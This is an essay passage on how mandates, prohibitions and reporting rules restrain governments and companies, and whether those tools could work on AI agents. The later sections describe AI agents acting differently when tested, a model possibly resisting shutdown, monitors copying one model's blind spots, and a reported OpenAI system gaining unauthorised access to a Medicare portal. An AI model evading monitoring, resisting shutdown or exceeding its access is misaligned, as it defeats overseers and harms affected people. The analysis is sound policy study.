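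The difference may therefore come from power, and a company with a government's powers might be no gentler. But companies today don't have those powers, so governments remain the greater danger. Governments also differ greatly from one another. Rummel attributed nearly all the killing to authoritarian and totalitarian governments, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. These differences suggest that restraints on governments matter, although peace and prosperity may also make it easier for a country to stay democratic.

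### How the three tools change

| Tool | For a company | For a state | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A charter or articles | A constitution that lists the government's powers | Courts, the legislature, regional governments |
| Prohibition | Criminal and competition law | Constitutional rights; treaties that ban torture or chemical weapons | Courts and voters; other states |
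| Report | Audited accounts | Freedom of information laws; international inspections | Journalists and opposition parties; other states |

The American constitution gives Congress a list of powers, much as an early charter gave a bridge company its one purpose. Like those charters, the list came to allow more over time. One of the listed powers is to regulate commerce between the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress use it to penalise a farmer for growing extra wheat to use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. The Court did not again find that a law on private conduct exceeded this power until 1995. Companies escaped narrow charters by moving to another state, but Congress needed only the agreement of the Supreme Court, which is part of the same federal government.

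A government can also try to rewrite its own reporting requirements. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request documents from public bodies. When journalists asked for details of MPs' expenses, the House of Commons resisted until the High Court ruled against it in 2008. In early 2009 ministers proposed exempting the details from the Act, then dropped the plan. The public learned about some of the worst claims, such as payments for a mortgage that no longer existed, only after someone leaked the files to a newspaper, and several MPs later went to prison.

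Brazil's random audits of municipalities worked partly because federal auditors and courts had authority over the mayors. A national government has no such authority above it, so it must either create its own inspectors or admit some from abroad.

### Giving each rule an enforcer

People who write constitutions usually restrain governments by dividing the state into parts that can resist one another. James Madison argued in 1788 that the officials in each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A president who exceeds his authority takes power from other officials, who then have a reason to object.

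In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this, and he gave the mills back. Australia's government ended Robodebt after conceding in the Federal Court that a debt was unlawful. Both governments stopped without anyone having to threaten their leaders with arrest.

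Separate branches may not restrain one another if the same people control them. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians compete mainly as parties, so Congress resists a president much more when the other party controls it. In a federal country, states run by the opposition can provide some of this restraint by suing the national government.

### Rights with an organisation behind them

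Constitutional rights also need enforcers. In *How constitutional rights matter*, Chilton and Versteeg (2020) combined worldwide statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five other countries. They report in a summary of the book, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, that only some rights are associated with better treatment of citizens.

| Associated with better outcomes | Not associated with better outcomes |
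|---|---|
| Forming trade unions | Free speech |
| Forming political parties | Freedom from torture |
| Freedom of religion | Freedom of movement |
| | Education and healthcare |

Chilton and Versteeg's explanation for the pattern is that a government has most of the weapons, so it will respect an inconvenient right only if violating it would do the government serious political harm. Citizens can do that harm only if they agree that the government has overstepped its limits and enough of them act together. Anyone thinking of joining a protest may stay at home for fear that few others will come. People can't exercise the right to unionise without a union, and a union already has members, money and a reason to resist. It can tell its members that a new law violates their rights and assure each of them that the others will turn up.

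Suppose a government would gain 20 from a crackdown but lose 100 if people resisted effectively. If it silences unconnected writers, there is perhaps a 40% chance that people agree it has broken the constitution and, if they do, a 20% chance that enough of them act. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8, so the government still comes out ahead. If it bans a union and those chances are 90% and 70%, the expected loss is 63, which is more than it gains.

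Chilton and Versteeg think this works even in autocracies, because rulers who use a constitution to justify their own powers find it awkward to ignore the rest. But they compare rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Russia's constitution protects religious freedom, yet the country's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation in 2017.

The statistics can't fully separate the effect of a right from the reasons a country adopted it. A government that already tolerates unions may be more willing to guarantee the right to form them. The finding still suggests that people drafting a constitution should protect the groups that could defend a right as well as the right itself.

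### The dispute over human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are harder to enforce than trade agreements. A country that breaks a trade agreement hurts its partners, who can retaliate, but a government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other governments. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she accounted for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was quite often associated with worse records than expected. No treaty was reliably associated with better records, though ratification by full democracies seemed to go with better practices.

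Her explanation is that ratifying has few consequences for a government when monitoring is weak, and it can relieve the pressure to do something harder. She also cautioned that the treaties may not have made anything worse. Governments with bad records might be keener to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, defends the more hopeful conclusion of her 2009 book. She accepts that governments seldom enforce human rights treaties against one another, but argues that citizens enforce them instead when they have a reason to campaign and some chance of success. She uses invented numbers to show how this could make the treaties' effects differ between countries.

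| Kind of state | Value of the promised right to citizens | Chance that a campaign succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| State in transition | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Stable autocracy | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

Simmons found that human rights treaties helped most in states that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights the treaties protect, and people in stable autocracies have little hope of winning them. Her evidence includes case studies of campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel.

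Simmons later tested whether citizens care about such promises by asking opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia about limits on the psychological abuse of detainees. She told a randomly chosen half that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing it. She concluded that people who know about a commitment hold their government to it. But the experiment measured only opinions, and agreeing with a survey question is much easier than joining a protest.

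Simmons and Hathaway disagree about how well the treaties work in stable democracies, but both expect little from them in stable dictatorships. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) likewise suggests that the treaties may be failing in the countries with the worst abuses.

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter, so a government whose conduct improved could receive the same rating as before. When he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention had better human rights records than those that had not. This finding weakens Hathaway's most pessimistic result, but it doesn't show that ratification caused the difference.

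### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Inspectors count nuclear material much as an auditor counts stock:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships out 20 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find only 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, an amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. This method is less reliable at large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

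Accounting of this kind can't reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. They normally went only where Iraq had declared material, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre.

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War allowed the United Nations (UN) to impose far more intrusive inspections. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The declared accounts had been roughly right, but they had not covered this enrichment work.

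The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

The protocol is much less effective against states that refuse it or stop cooperating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and in July 2025 it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections are probably part of the reason,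 along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

### Economic sanctions

Nobody can imprison a state, so other states often punish it by restricting trade or freezing its money. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assessed 115 such cases in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied both scores. They counted a result of 9 or more as a success, and 40 cases, about a third, qualified.

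The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in 1997 and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Military force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target did not make the demanded concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape found that sanctions worked in about 4% of the original 115 cases. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to the result. She would count a blockade that weakens an army before it surrenders as a success, while Pape would count it as a failure. Pape's figure is therefore the better guide for a government that wants to avoid war, and it suggests that sanctions alone are unlikely to achieve much.

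Both counts may miss some of the most successful cases, because when a government gives way to a threat of sanctions, the case may never appear in a list of sanctions imposed. The success rate also varies with the demand. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues put it at about half for modest demands and about a third for attempts to change a regime.

Sanctions, like corporate fines, can also miss the people responsible, since ordinary citizens may suffer most of the harm while their rulers find ways to avoid it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto UN sanctions against themselves, so some of the most powerful states are the hardest to punish.

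### Where restraint holds

*The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) compares what 175 countries' constitutions promised with what their governments did between 1900 and 2020. For each of 14 rules, such as free speech or judicial independence, a country scored 1 if its government kept the constitution's promise, 0 if it broke the promise, and 0.5 if the constitution made no promise.

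Countries' compliance with their constitutional promises had a correlation of 0.72 with democracy but only 0.26 with income per person. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in compliance that each could account for alone, about 52% and 7%. Part of the link with democracy is a matter of definition, because a country without free speech or opposition parties would hardly count as a democracy. The weak link with income is more informative, since it means that poor countries can keep their promises and rich ones can break them.

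Gutmann and his colleagues also compared each country with itself over time. Compliance was about 0.47 standard deviations higher when the constitution allowed a leader to be dismissed for violating it. Making officials swear to uphold the constitution had no clear effect. This fits the idea that penalties matter more than promises, but countries may add a dismissal clause just after a dictatorship falls, when compliance would improve anyway.

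South Korea had such a clause when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Its constitution also required the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it. Within about three hours, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to demand that he lift it. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

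In 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, also sent soldiers against the legislature. The army and most Peruvians supported him, and he closed Congress and stayed in power for another eight years. Both presidents violated their constitutions, but South Korea's president failed because enough soldiers, politicians and citizens refused to help him, and the Assembly had a quick, lawful way to organise their refusal.

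### American courts since 2025

Courts depend partly on governments choosing to obey them, even in the United States, which has a long tradition of independent courts. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, describes an Associated Press review of the first 15 months of Donald Trump's second term. District judges found that the administration had violated their orders in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. Judges also found more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration cases. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations during other recent presidents' full terms.

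An earlier Washington Post count found a higher rate. By mid-July 2025, plaintiffs had accused the government of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 cases it had lost, or 35%, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. The Post's count included accusations, while the Associated Press counted judges' findings.

The White House replied that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Higher courts sided with it, at least partly, in 15 of the 31 lawsuits. The Supreme Court also favoured the administration in 21 of 27 emergency orders issued by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*. But a government that disputes an order is normally supposed to obey it until a higher court lifts it. Officials eventually backed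 down in only about a third of the lawsuits.

Judges have limited means of forcing governments to obey. The news site Truthout points out that the US Marshals, who would enforce a punitive order, work under an official appointed by the executive. A judge can still put a defiant government at a disadvantage by no longer giving it the benefit of the doubt. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found more than 40 cases in which judges referred to the "presumption of regularity", the usual assumption that officials act properly, when criticising government lawyers.

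Some judges have gone further and held officials in contempt. In September 2026 a judge did so after the government deported an asylum-seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders (ABC News, 2026, *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker*). Trump had appointed that judge (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*). The next month a judge in Pennsylvania held three senior officials in civil contempt over the rearrest of a man whom a court had ordered released (Boyle, 2026, *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*).

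On 27 October 2026 immigration officers obeyed an order to release Ramon Quintero Alvarez by letting him walk into a public area outside the detention centre, then arrested him again moments later. IBTimes UK's *ICE Rearrest Practice Exposed as Judge Finds Officials in Contempt* (2026) reports that officers had done much the same in about 18 cases. The agency abandoned the practice within two weeks, after a judge questioned an official under oath. She held officials in contempt but imposed no further sanction because they had stopped. Judicial scrutiny seems to have changed the agency's conduct quickly, but officials have little reason to avoid similar tactics if they expect to escape a penalty by stopping when caught.

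A judge deciding one detainee's case may also not know how often the same agency has disobeyed other judges. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found no coordinated public record of the government disobeying court orders in cases challenging detention, and recommended that the federal courts start keeping one.

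## What the tools depend on and whether AI systems would meet those conditions

A court can fine a company, but someone has to collect the fine, and the company must have the money to pay it. Reports, mandates and prohibitions rely on similar conditions, which the rules themselves can't guarantee. Five such conditions recur in the history of companies and governments.

| Condition | Where it mattered |
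|---|---|
| Members can refuse, leak or go to prison | South Korean soldiers were reluctant to enforce martial law |
| Some rival has similar power | The federal government could take on Standard Oil |
| People have time to respond | Volkswagen cheated for years, but regulators could still stop it |
| The organisation has assets to lose | Subsidiaries polluted more when courts could not reach the parent company's money |
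| The organisation does not control the lawmakers | Parliament simply abolished the right to compensation that Burmah Oil had won |

An AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal, may not meet these conditions to begin with, and a company or ministry that meets them now may stop doing so as it gives its employees' work to such programs.

### Staff who can refuse

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as some did in Moscow in 1991. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds that a government can't badly mistreat the people its forces come from, because the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and rulers might welcome that. AI officials that rulers could control would not take bribes or build a following of their own.

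Kuipers suggested that a corporation, having no conscience of its own, might use the moral sense of its human members instead of subordinating it to profit. But he thought companies that treat human labour only as a means could plausibly work towards having no workers or shareholders. Such a firm would have no people to act as its conscience or leak documents to the press.

A company could lose much of this restraint long before its last employee left. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of them reports it. If software does most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 10%.

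AI agents might also refuse to break the law. Researchers are trying to design agents that obey it, an aim they call legal alignment. Kolt says that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. He would like agents to treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, not just as a list of penalties to avoid, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought citizens of a well-functioning legal system do. A company staffed by such agents might break the law less often than one staffed by people afraid of losing their jobs.

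But nobody yet knows how to produce that attitude reliably, or how to tell it apart from good behaviour under observation. AI agents often detect when they are being tested and act differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. In a human workforce, one unusually stubborn person can expose a fraud, but if one copy of a model stayed silent, the other copies would probably do the same.

### Penalties for software

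Penalties influence an agent only if they threaten something it wants to keep. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that conventional penalties suit AI poorly because AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom. Engineers could perhaps make them do so, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off. Penalties also would not prevent the many failures that come from incompetence, such as a customer-service agent misstating a company's policy.

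*Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki on companies controlled entirely by algorithms. A person who uses a company to plan an attack risks prison or death, and friends may try to stop them, whereas a company controlled by an algorithm risks only the resources it spends. The algorithm could also copy itself into companies in several countries, so a court could close one without affecting the others.

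These arguments apply most strongly to an AI system with no owner in control. If the system has an owner, the law can punish the owner, as it does when somebody's dog bites a neighbour. But the owner of an AI agent may have been unable to foresee or prevent what it did.

### Legal personhood for AI

Some lawyers would therefore let AI systems own property and be liable for their debts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands do recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on software rules, and Delaware is considering a scheme for companies run by AI.

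The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already offers a way round this. Someone forms a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, doubts that a company without members would be valid, but accepts that an AI system could effectively control a company.

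*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes legal personhood as a bundle of rights, duties, powers and liabilities that lawmakers can arrange differently for different purposes. A legislature could, for example, let an AI system hold money and defend a lawsuit without letting it vote. The legislature would not have to decide whether the system was conscious, since corporations have legal personality without being conscious.

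Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make the most detailed case that the law's existing tools could work on AI. They begin with the problem of identifying the wrongdoer. In their example, a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection, and it makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents tell him that his network has been using other people's connections illegally. Some of the programs no longer exist, the rest deny responsibility, and nobody can say how many separate agents there were.

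The law needs to connect each action to a human who might be responsible. Arbel and his co-authors think it must also identify the AI agent itself, as something with stable goals that a penalty can affect. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. Its actions would have legal force only with a secure digital certificate, which its AI manager could let other programs use for limited purposes.

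Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the A-corp would hold. Its AI manager would therefore have reason to check the programs under it and give real authority only to those that shared its goals. A-corps that did this badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with something to lose. A fine would then matter to an A-corp even if none of the programs running it cared about the law.

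This partly answers Kolt's objection, because an agent need not value money for its own sake to be deterred by the threat of losing it. But an A-corp with $1 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so it falls into the same deterrence trap as an underfunded subsidiary. Yampolskiy warns that an algorithm could set up a separate company to do something illegal and then cease to exist. Compulsory insurance would help more with accidents than with deliberate evasion. Competition might also favour A-corps that are good at hiding the harm they do over those that pay to prevent it.

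Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none should do so for now. People can trace a corporation's decisions to human beings, but even the makers of an AI system may not understand its actions. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, even though the car owned nothing. Chesterman would rather require companies to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems and set aside money for possible harm.

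The two proposals are more similar than they look, because an A-corp must have identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Both proposals fail if nobody responsible for the AI system has enough money to pay.

### Oversight by other AI systems

Human supervisors may be too slow to check AI agents' actions, regardless of who pays for the damage. A thousand agents that each took one action a second would take 3.6 million actions an hour. Checking them all, at a minute each, would take 60,000 people. A regulator could inspect a random sample instead, which would probably reveal a common fault but could easily miss a single disastrous action.

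Software is in some ways easier to supervise than an organization of people. A company can record everything an agent does, rerun it under different conditions and make it wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. Regulators can also withhold permission in advance, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX. But companies use agents largely to avoid waiting for people, and a company that approves every request within seconds isn't really supervising the agent.

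Some researchers want AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous, since the monitors may have the same faults as the agents they monitor. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they would still miss 10% if they were copies of one model that miss the same violations.

Rivals of similar power therefore have to be independent of each other. Three companies could compete fiercely for customers while all relying on the same supplier's model. A regulator that bought that model to check them would share the model's weaknesses.

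### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated bodies influence the rules or officials meant to restrain them, so that regulation comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery, because an official who relies on a company for technical information and hopes to work there later may come to see most problems as the company does. DuPont hired former regulators, which fits this pattern.

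The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why industries often win these contests. Suppose a weaker rule would be worth $20 million to each of five companies, or $100 million in total, and would cost 50 million customers $3 each, or $150 million. Each company would pay lobbyists to get the rule, but the time a customer would spend reading about it is worth more to her than $3.

Claims of capture are hard to prove. In 2025, New York legislators passed a bill on advanced AI that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against it, the governor negotiated the limits down to $1 million and $3 million. This could be capture, but she also wanted the law to resemble California's, and states have good reasons to avoid conflicts between their laws.

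A company can also influence what counts as obeying a law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague discrimination laws by adopting policies and complaints procedures, which judges then often accepted as evidence of fair treatment. If an AI company designs the first safety test, regulators may similarly adopt it as the standard.

### AI systems that write and enforce the law

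Lobbyists have to persuade someone else to write the law, but Kolt argues that AI agents may write, interpret and enforce rules that apply to themselves. For example, an AI agent that trades online might draft weaker rules for cryptocurrencies or enforce existing ones less strictly.

Governments have started to use AI to write laws. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after it passed. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI in national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with it. Some American judges have used it for research and drafting opinions.

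Kolt's closest example of an AI system helping to write its own rules is the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. The document names several Claude models as contributors alongside five employees, and the models often supplied first-draft text. This shows that a company will give an AI system the opportunity to influence its rules, but not that Claude used the opportunity for its own benefit. Anthropic's staff could also reject whatever Claude wrote.

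An AI system could weaken the separation of powers without any selfish aim. If the same model drafted a bill, advised the minister and helped the judge, the branches would remain legally separate but might repeat one another's mistakes. Kolt also worries about laws that change too fast for people to follow, or that demand precautions only a machine could take.

AI could also enforce laws far more thoroughly. Kolt fears "perfect enforcement", in which machines detect and punish every minor offence, because it could make civil disobedience impossible and people could be punished before they could challenge a bad law. Companies that build the enforcement agents might also direct them to ignore some violations. But an honest government could use such agents to find tax evasion that human inspectors miss. The outcome depends a good deal on who controls the agents and whether anyone independent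 can check them.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* connects these problems through a general argument about why institutions serve people. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need their work. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate children and extend political rights, whatever its leaders think of the public.

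In the paper's example, someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all gain by supplying it. The customer has money mainly because she does useful work too. Payments to workers have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give most people power over what the economy produces.

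People could lose influence to AI systems gradually, without a sudden takeover. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. As companies grow richer, they can also spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. People might stay comfortable while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and his colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

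*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is doubtful because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political stability. If automation caused mass unemployment and unrest, it might disrupt the investment that AI needs to keep improving.

Democracies also support many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners receive money and healthcare funded mostly by other people's taxes, partly because pensioners vote. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. These examples suggest that voting and law can protect people for a long time after a government stops needing their labour.

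But Norway still needs human teachers, soldiers and civil servants, and its pensioners have working relatives who also vote. There is no known example of a state that could do without almost all of its people. The Norwegian case better supports strengthening institutions before the need for human labour falls than expecting them to survive without preparation.

### Laws on AI companies

The companies that build advanced AI still meet most of the five conditions. They have human employees, valuable assets and strong competitors, and governments can sue them. Lawmakers have therefore begun to apply the older tools to the companies, mostly through reporting requirements.

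| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office | The state's financial regulator |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the company learns that its model was involved | When the company discovers the incident | When the company determines that an incident has occurred |
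| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a law too. The rules in the table cover only the developers of the most powerful models, and the American fines are small for such companies. If hiding an incident would save a company $50 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A European fine could reach €600 million for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the expected fine at that maximum would exceed the $50 million gain when the chance of discovery was more than one in twelve.

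How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as the fines it sets. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The state also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into a computer system but hurt nobody.

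California's law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, which helps preserve one of the conditions that automation threatens. The law also borrows from criminal prohibitions. Kolt notes that the California and New York laws refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. This lets lawmakers describe dangerous behaviour without declaring that software can be a criminal.

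President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Gujarat trial suggests that its value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also gives it a specified mandate. The White House accord adds no comparable power to stop a release, so a company that signed it and later backed out would mainly risk embarrassment.

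### The Australian Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows what reporting deadlines can and can't achieve. An OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, reportedly in June 2026. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

| Delay | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's awareness | 32 days | 91 days |
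| From awareness to telling the government | 10 days | 40 days |

Even the shortest possible delay in telling the government was longer than New York's 72 hours and the five days that the European code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. The actual delay may also have exceeded California's 15 days. These limits serve only as comparisons, because none of those rules requires a company to tell the Australian government anything. A company can also need time to find out what happened, although it could send a brief warning first and the details later.

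The more serious weakness is that all three deadlines start only once the company knows something. Even if OpenAI had told Australia within an hour of becoming aware of the access, at least a month would have passed since it happened. A strict deadline may also give a company a reason not to look closely, just as chemical manufacturers had a reason not to look for evidence against their products.

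Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring companies to record what their agents do outside the company and to review those records within a fixed time. They could also collect reports from the organisations whose systems the agents enter, because Hugging Face noticed the attack on its platform before OpenAI did. If a hospital or government department reported an intrusion that the AI company had not mentioned, the regulator would know to ask for the company's records.
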